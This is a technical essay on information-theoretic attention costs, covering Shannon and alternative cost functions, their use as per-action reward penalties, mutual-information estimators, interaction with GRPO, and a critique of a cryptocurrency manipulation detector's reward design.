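where $\pi$ is the base rate, $p$ is the posterior, $\kappa$ is a scale factor and $T$ is any strictly convex function. Mutual information is the case where $T$ is entropy with its sign reversed. In the two-state ball task, the best accuracy satisfies $r = \kappa T'(P)$, so the reward that brings someone to a given accuracy reveals the slope of $T$ there. If the pooled subjects were one person, an extra percentage point of accuracy would cost that person 0.05 points at 67% and 0.95 points at 75%, a nineteenfold rise. The Shannon cost allows a rise of about 60% over the same range.

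This freedom makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any accuracy that rises smoothly with the reward fits some $T$. Dean and Neligh limited it by adding only one parameter. They tried a generalized entropy for $T$ and, separately, mutual information raised to a power, which isn't posterior-separable. In the red-ball experiment, both fit about equally well and much better than plain mutual information, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The best-fitting power was 4.2, so doubling the information would multiply the processing cost by about 19.

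The two repairs differ in their predictions about base rates, since posteriors change with the prior only under the power cost. Dean and Neligh varied the prior odds in a version of the task with 47 or 53 red balls. Only one of their six comparisons with the posteriors at even prior odds showed a significant difference. This result favors posterior separability, but the power cost also best described the largest group of subjects in that experiment (43%), so the question is open.

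Neither change does anything about perceptual distance. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed neighborhood-based costs to handle it. The designer groups states that are hard to tell apart into overlapping neighborhoods $X_i$, and charges separately for the information that distinguishes states within each one:

$$K = \sum_i \mu(X_i)\,\kappa_i\, I_i.$$

Here $\mu(X_i)$ is the probability that the state lies in neighborhood $i$, $\kappa_i$ is the cost per unit of information there, and $I_i$ is the mutual information between signal and state given that the state lies in that neighborhood. For the balls, Dean and Neligh used one neighborhood containing every count and a small one for each adjacent pair, such as 50 and 51. An abrupt switch from "below" to "above" at the line has a high cost because the whole change falls within one small neighborhood. A gradual switch has a lower cost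 because, for small changes in the probability of an answer, the information grows with the square of the change, so ten small steps cost about a tenth as much as one step of the same total size. The agent therefore makes more errors near the line than far from it, as the subjects did. Some form of neighborhood cost best described 73% of the subjects, compared with 17% for plain mutual information.

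Mutual information also undercounts the work of repeated readings. Suppose the quick monitor reads each message twice and the two readings err independently. Together the two verdicts carry 0.32 bits about whether the message is a scam. The first reading costs 0.21 bits, so the second costs only 0.11, although it takes the same work. The base rate distorts the cost even more. If scams make up 1 in 1,000 messages instead of 100 in 1,000, a reading with the same recall and false-alarm rate costs 0.0027 bits, nearly 80 times less.

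Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, take constant marginal cost as their starting point. Two independent signals must cost the sum of their separate costs, and a signal that arrives with probability one half must cost half as much. (Mutual information meets the second condition but fails the first.) Together with two technical conditions, this leaves only a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences:

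$$K = \sum_{i \ne j} \beta_{ij}\, D(P_i \,\|\, P_j).$$

$P_i$ is the distribution of signals in state $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ expresses how hard it is to tell state $i$ from state $j$. The formula can therefore also account for perceptual distance, by giving a large $\beta$ to disguised scams and honest messages. With both weights equal to 1, the quick monitor's reading has a cost of 4.7 bits and two readings have a cost of 9.4, whatever the base rate. The formula's drawback for machines is that it assigns infinite cost to complete certainty, such as a detector that always flags one message and never another, so a designer could apply it only to noisy signals.

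Some information can be made more costly than other information in less drastic ways. *Modeling information acquisition* lists several alternatives, including work by David Walker-Jones in which some attributes of an option are more costly to learn than others. A marketplace could use the same idea to set a low cost for attention to the sender's account age and a higher cost for attention to the text.

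A further variant, α-mutual information, changes how the measure averages over states. In the version due to the statistician Robin Sibson it is

$$I_\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log_2 \sum_y \Big(\sum_x P(x)\,P(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this measure becomes ordinary mutual information. Larger values of $\alpha$ give rare states more influence, and in the limit of infinite $\alpha$ the base rate has no effect. The quick monitor's verdict then requires $\log_2(0.80 + 0.95) = 0.81$ bits, whether scams are one message in ten or one in a thousand. Watching for rare events therefore no longer counts as almost no processing, but two readings still count as less than twice as much processing as one.

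### Hours of reasoning for one bit

Whatever the choice of $T$, $\beta$ or $\alpha$, all these formulas are limited because they depend only on how likely each state is and how likely each signal or verdict is in each state. They therefore assign the same cost to two programs that give the same verdict on every item, even if one takes a millisecond and the other takes a week.

For mutual information the point has an exact form. Let $x$ now be the whole item, $y$ the verdict and $H$ entropy:

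$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid x).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the verdict once the item is known. It is zero for a deterministic detector, so the mutual information equals $H(y)$, the entropy of the verdict. For a yes-or-no verdict, this entropy is at most one bit, reached when the detector flags half of all items, and it is zero when the detector flags everything.

In an artificial example, each item is a random string of 1,000 binary digits. A hash function is a fixed procedure that scrambles a string into one that looks random, and a program can apply it repeatedly, each time to the previous result. With a good hash function, nobody knows a faster way to get the result of a billion rounds than to run them all.

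| What the program does | Work per item | Information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flags if the first digit is 1 | One lookup | 1 bit |
| Flags if the first digit is 1 after a billion rounds of hashing | A billion hash computations | About 1 bit |
| Reasons for an hour, then flags regardless | An hour | 0 bits |
| Copies the item into a log | One pass over the string | 1,000 bits |

Measured by information, the log requires a thousand times as much processing as the billion hashes, though it takes less work than almost anything else on the list. This happens because, in Shannon's theory, anything that follows from known facts counts as already known. Once the program has the string, the result of the hashing is fully determined, so there is no uncertainty left to measure, even though the program still has to compute the result.

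The ball experiments have the same gap. Everything a subject needed was on the screen, and the answer carried at most one bit. Subjects who guessed avoided the effort of counting. This may well explain some of their departures from what the Shannon cost predicts, since telling 49 balls from 51 takes a careful count, while telling 41 from 60 takes only a glance.

Penalizing the information in a monitor's flag doesn't discourage long reasoning if the monitor writes out its reasoning before it decides. The designer could also penalize the information in the written reasoning, which would certainly exceed one bit, but that still wouldn't measure length. If the monitor writes the same thousand words of boilerplate about every message, those words carry no information about the message and add nothing to the penalty, although each one takes computing time.

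### Charging for sensitivity

A defender of mutual information can answer that it penalizes a detector for how much its verdict depends on the item, not for how much work it does. A designer may want to limit that dependence for its own sake. For instance, someone who sees only the flags on a set of private messages learns at most one bit about each message, however long the detector spent on it, and a penalty on information tightens that limit further. A designer may also want a monitor to ignore accidental details of wording. A slow procedure that strips out those details may be worth having, but a penalty on computation would discourage it.

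The reply is sound, but its implications for deterministic detectors are weaker than they seem. Suppose one detector flags every message that mentions gift cards, another weighs hundreds of faint cues across the whole conversation, and each flags 12.5% of messages. The mutual information is 0.54 bits per message for both. For a deterministic detector, mutual information depends only on how often it flags, so a penalty on it can't favor the simpler rule.

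What such a charge does is tax flags. At a flagging rate of 12.5%, one more flag adds $\log_2 7 = 2.8$ bits. In the marketplace, where a caught scam earns 5 points and a false alarm loses 1, flagging pays without any charge whenever the chance of a scam exceeds 17%. At one point per bit, the detector should flag only above about 63%. A designer who wanted that could simply raise the penalty for false alarms. (Above a flagging rate of one half the tax becomes a subsidy, and each further flag makes the output cheaper.)

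To penalize dependence on details, the designer has to give the detector a way to depend on them less. A random policy can react weakly to a feature by flagging slightly more often when it is present, and it receives a smaller penalty for a weak reaction than for a strong one. The designer can also apply the noise and the penalty earlier, to an internal summary of the message that the detector must use to reach its verdict. A summary that records hundreds of cues then receives a larger penalty than one that records a single word, even if the detector flags equally often with either. Training has to estimate that penalty because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network.

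## How does an information cost become part of a reward?

Mutual information belongs to a whole policy, but training usually scores one action at a time. To put the cost into a reward, a designer has to break it into charges for single actions. Write $s$ for the input (a whole message) and $a$ for the action (flag or pass). These are the usual letters in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for what it tries. The objective is then

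$$\mathbb{E}[U(a,s)] - \lambda\, I(s;a).$$

### One charge per action

Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ on input $s$, and let $p(a)$ be how often it takes that action overall. This overall frequency, the marginal, is the policy's average over the distribution of inputs $d(s)$:

$$p(a) = \sum_s d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the policy does on a particular input and what it does in general:

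$$I(s;a) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a)}\right].$$

The marketplace example measured information by how much a verdict changed the belief about a message. Measuring it from the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/p(a)$ gives the same number because, by Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the input's probability given the action divided by the input's prior probability.

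The last expression is an average over single actions, so training can subtract $\lambda\log(\pi(a\mid s)/p(a))$ from the reward for each action, and the subtractions average out to $\lambda I(s;a)$. For the quick monitor, suppose every scam has an 80% chance of a flag and every harmless message a 5% chance. It flags 12.5% of messages overall, which gives these charges:

| Message and verdict | Share of messages | Charge in bits |
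|---|---|---|
| Scam, flagged | 8% | 2.68 |
| Scam, passed | 2% | −2.13 |
| Harmless, flagged | 4.5% | −1.32 |
| Harmless, passed | 85.5% | 0.12 |

The weighted average is 0.21 bits, as before. Two of the charges are negative. These apply to the monitor's errors, and they add to its reward because an error makes the verdict less informative. The average charge can never be negative, because mutual information is never negative.

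In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) use a learning algorithm that, at each step, multiplies the log-ratio for the chosen action by a fixed coefficient and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. (This is the cognitive scientist Chris R. Sims, not the economist.) The rest of the algorithm is standard SARSA, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

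### Why it can pass for an ordinary reward

Policy-gradient methods train a stochastic policy by sampling an action, observing its reward, and adjusting the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the action more likely in proportion to that reward. The average update, $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi(a\mid s)]$, is correct when the reward for a given action on a given input doesn't depend on $\theta$. The information cost does depend on $\theta$, since it contains both $\pi$ and $p$, so it isn't obvious that the same update works.

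It does if the distribution of inputs is fixed. Differentiating the average charge gives three terms:

$$\nabla I = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a)} \;+\; \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) \;-\; \sum_a p(a)\,\nabla\log p(a).$$

In the second term, $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ is just $\nabla\pi$. The probabilities of all actions on an input add up to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. The third term vanishes for the same reason, applied to $p$. What remains is

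$$\nabla I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a)}\;\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

which is the update for an ordinary reward. The training program can compute the log-ratio, freeze it as a plain number and subtract it. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) proves similar results for entropy and for a different information term, and in both cases the logarithm acts as a fixed cost.

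The sampled log-ratio has to go into the reward as a frozen number, not into the loss that many training programs also have and differentiate automatically. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analyzed both placements in *A Comedy of Estimators*, with a fixed reference policy in place of $p$. In the reward, the log-ratio gives the correct gradient. In the loss, the software computes only the second of the three terms above, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. They trained two language models on mathematics problems with the log-ratio in the loss, using four penalty sizes for each model, and training became unstable in five of the eight combinations.

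A monitor with only two verdicts, flag and pass, can avoid sampling. For each message, the program can compute the average penalty over both verdicts from the policy's probabilities. The derivative of this average contains the useful first term, so the penalty can go into the loss in this form.

The derivation also assumed that the monitor's actions don't change which inputs arrive. This is true for a queue of messages from senders who never react, but not for an agent in a maze, where each move determines what the agent sees next. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, where they trained agents to reveal or conceal a goal, depending on the sign of the information term. Their gradient had to include the effect of actions on the states visited later, but they could still estimate it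 from sampled episodes by counting the information terms from later steps, as well as the current one, when evaluating each action.

### Estimating the charge

The policy network outputs $\pi(a\mid s)$, so only the marginal $p(a)$ has to be estimated. With two verdicts, this is a single number, the flagging rate, and a running average is enough to estimate it. Wu and Sims start with equal frequencies for all actions and shift the estimate a little towards each action the agent takes. For continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints, *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) keeps a running mean and variance and treats the marginal as a normal distribution.

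A wrong estimate of the marginal errs in a known direction. If the program uses $q$ in place of $p$, the average charge becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{q(a)}\right] = I(s;a) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The extra divergence is never negative, so the charge is an upper bound on the information. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) use this fact in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* to show that the best choice of $q$ is the true marginal. The quick monitor flags 12.5% of messages. If $q$ gave flagging a probability of 50%, the charge would be 0.67 bits per message instead of 0.21.

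Running averages fail when the information cost applies to a long text or an internal summary of hundreds of numbers, because almost every value occurs only once. One can instead train a second network to approximate the marginal, or average the policy over the other inputs in the same batch. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that both methods give upper bounds on mutual information as long as $\pi$ is available. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, found the batch average numerically unstable when they used it to reduce information. They offer a different upper bound, the average of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over real pairs of input and action minus its average over shuffled pairs. This bound is easy to compute but can be loose. For the quick monitor it gives 0.42 bits, about twice the true figure. If a learned approximation replaces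 $\pi$, the result may no longer be an upper bound.

A discriminator can estimate the charge without either probability. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, used one in simulations of inattentive managers. They collect pairs of observation and action, shuffle some so that the actions no longer match the observations, and train a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. In the marketplace, a scam paired with a flag makes up 8% of real pairs and 10% × 12.5%, or 1.25%, of shuffled pairs. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each kind, the correct odds that such a pair is real are 8 to 1.25, or 6.4 to 1. The logarithm of 6.4 is 2.68 bits, which is the charge for flagging a scam in the table above. The discriminator's estimate can be too high or too low, and the program has to keep retraining the discriminator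 because the policy keeps changing.

### Why a lower bound is a bad thing to penalize

The best-known neural estimators also compare real pairs with shuffled ones, but they produce lower bounds. A network $T$, the critic, scores each pair, and training adjusts it to make the following as large as possible:

$$I(s;a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(s,a)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(s,a)}\right].$$

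The better the critic, the closer the estimate comes to the truth from below. (Poole and colleagues point out that the version most people compute from finite samples, MINE, is strictly neither an upper nor a lower bound.)

Lower bounds suit designers who want to increase information, because raising a lower bound eventually raises the quantity above it. But when a designer wants to reduce information, the policy can lower its penalty either by using less information or by using it in a form the critic fails to detect, and the reward is the same for both. For example, the program that flags a string if the first digit is 1 after a billion rounds of hashing gives a verdict that carries about one bit about the string. No critic of practical size would find the connection, so the estimate would be near zero and the program would incur almost no penalty. A trained monitor is unlikely to learn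 to hash, but training against a weak critic does favor using information in ways the critic misses.

Another lower bound, InfoNCE, can't exceed $\log K$ for a batch of $K$ pairs, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64. A penalty based on it would count at most 6 bits for an internal summary, whether the summary carries 10 bits or 1,000, so it would do little to reduce information above that limit. Estimators like MINE have no such limit, but Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that under some conditions their variance can grow exponentially with the true information.

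The problem can also appear when only part of the input matters. In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) want policies whose actions reveal little about one sensitive variable, such as an employee's medical status. Leaving the variable out of the input isn't enough, because other inputs may correlate with it. The network's output probabilities aren't enough to calculate how much an action reveals about the variable, because they depend on everything else in the input too. So they train a model to guess the sensitive variable $u$ from the action, and estimate the information as the average of $\log p(u\mid a) - \log p(u)$. If the overall frequencies of $u$ are known, a poor model can only make this estimate too low, so a policy could look private merely because the model is weak.

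Even with newer methods, it isn't settled which estimator to use. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new methods on synthetic data and images, and found that each broad class beat all the others in some settings. Recent estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise, take a lot of computation and weren't always better. The choice of estimator hardly matters for a flag-or-pass monitor, since counting flags gives the marginal, but it matters a great deal if the penalty is on what happens inside the network.

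### A price for each source

Such an internal charge needs a policy in two stages. Mu and colleagues use an encoder that turns the input into a noisy summary $z$, and a decision stage that sees only the summary. If the input comes from several sources $s^1,\dots,s^M$, each source gets its own encoder and its own price:

$$U(a,s) \;-\; \sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m\, I(z^m;s^m) \;-\; \lambda_a\, I(a;z).$$

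In the marketplace, $s^1$ might be the sender's account details and $s^2$ the text of the conversation. The last term separately penalizes how much of the combined summary the decision uses, and the designer can set $\lambda_a$ to zero.

The encoder controls how much information it passes on by choosing how much noise to add. Suppose the source is a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the summary carries $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1/\sigma^2)$ bits, which is 0.16 bits at $\sigma=2$ and 1.16 bits at $\sigma=0.5$. Scaling up the signal before adding the noise doesn't avoid the penalty, because the number of bits depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. The decision stage can't add information about the original input by processing the summary, so a penalty on the summary's information also limits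 how much the action can carry.

This design is close to an older idea, the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. A bottleneck looks for a summary $z$ that predicts a label $y$, such as scam or harmless, while carrying as little as possible about the input:

$$\max\; I(z;y) - \beta\, I(z;s).$$

The information bottleneck coincides with rational inattention when the decision stage outputs a probability for each label and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Given a summary $z$, the best it can do is report the true posterior, which earns $-H(y\mid z)$ on average. That equals $I(z;y) - H(y)$, and training can't affect $H(y)$. Maximizing this payoff minus an information cost is therefore the same as maximizing $I(z;y)$ minus that cost, which is the bottleneck problem.

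With other payoffs, the two differ. The bottleneck weights every bit of information about the label equally, whereas a reward that subtracts 100 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm favors summaries that keep whatever prevents misses. A designer who trains a detector with a plain bottleneck in effect accounts for the penalties for errors only later, when choosing a threshold, and by then the summary may have lost the evidence the threshold depends on.

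In neural networks, the usual version of the bottleneck comes from a 2016 paper by Alexander Alemi and colleagues. It replaces the marginal distribution of the summary with a standard normal distribution, which gives a simple formula for the penalty:

$$\text{loss} = -\log q(y\mid z) + \beta\, D\big(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big).$$

This is the upper bound from a fixed $q$ again. Cheng and colleagues criticize it as a badly biased estimate of information, since summaries rarely follow a standard normal distribution. The bias matters less when the bound is used as a penalty, because the true information can't exceed it. But the penalty also increases when the overall distribution of summaries isn't standard normal, even if the summaries carry little information about the input.

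### Compared with what?

Two popular penalties have almost the same formula as the mutual information penalty but compare the policy with a different baseline. Entropy regularization rewards a policy for staying random, which amounts to penalizing departures from equal probabilities. KL regularization penalizes departures from a chosen reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. Both baselines stay fixed during training, whereas the mutual information penalty compares the policy with its own average behavior.

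The difference is largest for a monitor that ignores the messages. The table gives the penalties in bits per message and the resulting points per thousand messages, at one point per bit.

| Monitor | Entropy-style penalty | Mutual information | Net points, entropy-style | Net points, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Flags by coin toss | 0 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
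| Quick | 0.67 | 0.21 | −315 | 141 |

A monitor that passes every message needs no information about them, yet it gets the largest possible penalty under the entropy-style rule because it never flags anything. A monitor that tosses a coin gets no penalty and scores highest of the three. Mu and colleagues found a similar distortion in their simulated manager, whose profits under an entropy penalty fell below what it could have earned by paying everyone nothing.

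The two penalties differ mathematically only in the default flag rate, which the entropy-style penalty fixes at 50% and the other sets to the monitor's own average. For a flag-or-pass monitor, the best policy under the entropy-style penalty is the logistic formula with equal weights, which in the marketplace gives 97% recall and a 33% false-alarm rate. That policy flags 40% of messages. If the designer makes 40% the new default and solves again, the monitor flags 32%. Repeating the process gives 26% and eventually settles at 17%, where the default matches the monitor's average. This is the optimal inattentive monitor, with 87% recall and a 9.3% false-alarm rate. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that alternating between solving for the policy and updating the default converges when the values of future states are held fixed. This method is useful in small problems where the designer can list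 every input. In larger ones, using a running average of flags as the default gradually achieves the same result.

KL regularization differs in another way when the reference is a language model. The reference model's answer already depends on the prompt, so a policy identical to the reference incurs no penalty, however much of the prompt it uses. Shah and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty, which are to keep training from degrading the model's language, erasing its other skills or exploiting flaws in the reward. These are good reasons, but they don't concern attention. A monitor built from a language model could be trained with a large KL penalty and still use every detail of every message.

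### What survives a comparison within a group

Many language models now learn by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each input, the model samples several answers, and the program scores each one against the others. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, write the score, called the advantage, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is zero if all the rewards are equal. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

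Suppose the program subtracts the same penalty $c$ from every reward in the group. The mean also falls by $c$, so

$$(r_i - c) - (\mu - c) = r_i - \mu,$$

and the standard deviation doesn't change either. The penalty disappears. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove the general result that GRPO can't see a reward shared by the whole group. Mutual information is exactly this kind of quantity if the program computes it once for the policy, or once for the batch, and subtracts $\lambda I(s;a)$ from every score. The training log would show lower rewards at a higher $\lambda$, and the monitor would learn as if $\lambda$ were zero.

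A charge for each action survives, because flag and pass have different charges. Suppose the quick monitor samples four verdicts on one scam and gets three flags and a pass. At one point per bit, before any division by $\sigma$:

| Verdict | Points | After shared charge of 0.21 | Advantage | After the action's own charge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 5 | 4.79 | 1.25 | 2.32 | 0.05 |
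| Flag | 5 | 4.79 | 1.25 | 2.32 | 0.05 |
| Flag | 5 | 4.79 | 1.25 | 2.32 | 0.05 |
| Pass | 0 | −0.21 | −3.75 | 2.13 | −0.14 |

The first column gives the monitor's advantages with no charge. With action-level charges, flagging this scam is barely better than passing it, so the push towards higher recall almost stops. This agrees with the theory, since the quick monitor's recall of 80% is not far below the optimum of 87% at this price.

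When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. Each flag then gets an advantage of 0.58 and the pass gets −1.73, and the charge doesn't change these values until $\lambda$ reaches 1.04 points per bit, where passing overtakes flagging and the signs reverse. For the same reason, a gap of 5 points on a scam and a gap of 1 point on a harmless message get equal weight, although the designer penalized misses five times as heavily as false alarms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division also gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

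Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this. Lin and colleagues still divide, but they use one scale for the whole batch, which changes the length of the training step and not its direction. Either method would suit an information cost better than the original formula.

The estimate of $p(a)$ also has to come from many different messages, not from a single group. All the answers in a group respond to the same message, so the frequency of flags among them estimates $\pi(\text{flag}\mid s)$. Using that frequency as $p(a)$ would make the log-ratio close to zero for every message, and the monitor would incur almost no penalty for using information. Gao and colleagues give another reason for caution about any reward that depends on the other samples in a group, because GRPO then trains each answer to score higher than the others in its group. A bonus for differing from the others keeps a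 third of its intended weight in groups of four and none in groups of two.

An exact penalty in the loss also avoids the cancellation, because the group comparison does not apply to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes GRPO's own KL penalty as part of the loss, so most GRPO programs already have a place for such a term.

Published reward formulas don't always show which kind of information cost the code applies. *Hide-and-Shill* (2025) describes a market manipulation detector whose reward subtracts $\lambda\, I(s_t;a_t)$ as a single term. Whether the detector learns anything from that term depends on what the code computes for each action.

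### Setting the price

A designer can base $\lambda$ on a real expense if there is one. Mu and colleagues suggest that attention costs may represent actual spending on monitoring. If sending a sensor's verdicts costs money per digit, and the sensor encodes them efficiently, the fee per digit converted into points is a reasonable $\lambda$. A price per bit can represent a computing bill only if every bit takes about the same amount of work to obtain.

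When no real expense determines $\lambda$, the weight on information cost, the usual method is to train many monitors with different values of $\lambda$ and plot what each one achieves. This approximates the accuracy–cost frontier, which is the best accuracy attainable at each level of cost. Wu and Sims did this in two small grid worlds, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0 to 5. They averaged over 50 random seeds, training each agent for 1,000 episodes and then testing it for 100. They plotted reward against the information the trained agent used, estimated as the average log-ratio over the states it visited. This is better than plotting against $\lambda$, because rescaling the rewards changes what a given $\lambda$ means. For a detector of rare events, the values of $\lambda$ need to be close together in the region where recall falls, since a sweep that doubles $\lambda$ each time could miss the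 whole decline.

Fixing a budget avoids the sweep. Cundy and Ermon require the information to stay below a limit $\epsilon$ and turn the limit into a price that training itself adjusts:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\,(I - \epsilon).$$

The program can alternate between improving the policy and adding a small multiple of $I-\epsilon$ to $\lambda$. With a budget of 0.15 bits, $\lambda$ rises if the quick monitor uses 0.21 bits and falls, though never below zero, if it uses 0.10 bits. This form is natural for privacy because the designer cares about the limit.

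It is hard to know in advance how many bits detection needs. A budget of 0.15 bits per item would restrain the quick monitor, but a detector that flags 1% of items can't convey more than 0.08 bits per verdict, so its penalty weight would drop to zero and the budget would have no effect. It may make more sense to fix the recall at, say, 90% and train the monitor to reach it with the least information and an acceptable number of false alarms. Errors in the estimate of $I$ also affect the budget. If the estimate is a lower bound, the penalty weight may fall to zero while the monitor is well over its limit.

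The monitor may collapse to a constant answer whichever method sets the price. Above about 3.75 points per bit in the marketplace, a constant answer is optimal under the reward the designer chose. Similarly, the manager simulated by Mu and colleagues drifted towards a flat pay schedule as $\lambda$ rose. Training can also produce a constant answer at prices where looking is still worthwhile. Early in training, the monitor can't tell scams from harmless messages, so reacting to a message loses points and earns few, and the quickest way to raise the reward is to stop reacting.

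Leaving that state is harder than entering it. If the monitor flags 0.1% of messages at random, a GRPO group of eight verdicts contains a flag only 0.8% of the time. In all the other groups the eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the monitor learns nothing. Training without the information penalty at first, and then raising $\lambda$ slowly, should make the monitor less likely to get stuck this way. Adjusting $\lambda$ to meet an information budget is of limited help. When the monitor ignores the messages, its information use falls below the budget and $\lambda$ drops to zero, but a monitor that almost never flags anything still has almost no caught scams to learn from.

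## Has a detector been trained this way?

Only one published detector of fraud, intrusion or abuse seems to have a rational inattention penalty in its reward. It comes from *Hide-and-Shill*, a July 2025 paper on people who promote cryptocurrencies to inflate the price. The detector outperformed every other detector in the paper's tests, but the paper doesn't compare training with and without the penalty, and its description of the training omits the penalty.

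### Shillers, followers and a detector

*Hide-and-Shill* treats detection as a game between three kinds of agent. A shiller writes misleading posts by picking one of 20 templates drawn from real posts and filling in the name of a thinly traded token and a promised return, such as 500%. Some followers imitate ordinary users and reply to posts that match their interests, while others act as bots that flood a thread with praise once it attracts attention. The detector labels each comment in the thread as manipulative or harmless. Its inputs are the thread's text, the connections between users, the token's price and trading volume, and a profile of the influencer.

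The language model DeepSeek-32B generates the shiller's posts, and the detector is built on another, Llama 3. Claude 3.5 uses the history of earlier rounds to suggest new tactics, so the detector faces an opponent that keeps changing. Training uses GRPO.

The researchers collected 100,000 Twitter posts and 600,000 comments from 2020 to 2024 using 32 hype-related keywords such as "airdrop". They labelled 8.7% of the threads manipulative, based on lists from more than 200 Telegram groups that organize pump-and-dump schemes, unusual surges in price and volume, and expert review of 10,000 cases. They also added tens of thousands of synthetic posts.

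### What the reward pays for

For a thread with $n$ comments, the paper's Equation 4 gives the reward as

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i^*]\,\log\left(1+\frac{|P_{t+\Delta}-P_t|}{P_t}\right) - \lambda\, I(s_t;a_t).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the detector's label for comment $i$ and $y_i^*$ is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. $P_t$ is the token's price at the time of the thread, and $P_{t+\Delta}$ is its price after a delay, often 60 or 90 minutes. The abstract describes these price reactions as ground truth, but the formula also needs the correct labels, and the prices only determine how much reward the detector gets for each label it gets right.

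Take a thread of ten comments, two of them manipulative. Before any charge for attention, and with natural logarithms, three simple detectors would earn these rewards:

| Detector | Price doesn't move | Price moves 2% | Price moves 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything harmless | 0 | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| Labels everything correctly | 0 | 0.20 | 1.82 |
| Labels everything manipulative | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

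When the price doesn't move, a correct label earns nothing and the reward consists only of the attention charge. A manipulation attempt that fails to move the market therefore does not train the detector to recognize the next one. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the thread. If the whole crypto market falls 20% in an hour, a correct label from that hour earns about nine times as much as one followed by a 2% move.

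A correct "harmless" label earns as much as a correct flag, so a detector that never flags anything collects 80% of the available reward in this thread. If 8.7% of comments were manipulative and prices moved equally after every comment, it would collect 91%. In the marketplace example, a miss reduced the reward five times as much as a false alarm, but here both reduce it equally before the price weighting. The weighting restores some of the difference if manipulation does move prices. Suppose prices move 20% after manipulative comments and 2% after harmless ones. A miss then reduces the reward by 0.18 on average and a false alarm by 0.02.

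These amounts determine how high $\lambda$ can go before the detector does best by labelling everything harmless. If each comment is treated separately and the base rate stays at 8.7%, the limit is about 0.04 per nat when the price always moves 10%. It is about 0.8 when the price moves 20% after manipulative comments and 2% after harmless ones. *Hide-and-Shill* describes $\lambda$ as "calibrated from market data" and cites Sims's 2003 paper, but gives no value or calibration procedure. It also doesn't explain how to estimate the mutual information between a thread, which the detector represents with 1,024 numbers, and a whole list of labels.

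### Where the charge goes missing

The methods section states the reward again, as Equation 10, and this time the formula has no attention charge. The paper doesn't explain the change. Its training algorithm then uses $\lambda$ for something else:

$$r_t = \lambda\, r_t^{(i)} + (1-\lambda)\, r_t^{(g)}.$$

This blends two rewards, apparently one for the individual and one for the group. Raising this $\lambda$ shifts weight from one to the other and has nothing to do with attention. A second algorithm, for the version with language models, computes rewards from the market's response alone.

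Even if the researchers did include the charge, it might have had no effect. Equation 4 subtracts one amount for the whole thread, and a charge shared by a whole group cancels under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Also, if the detector flags every comment whose score passes a fixed threshold, the mutual information equals the entropy of its labels, so the charge would mainly discourage flags.

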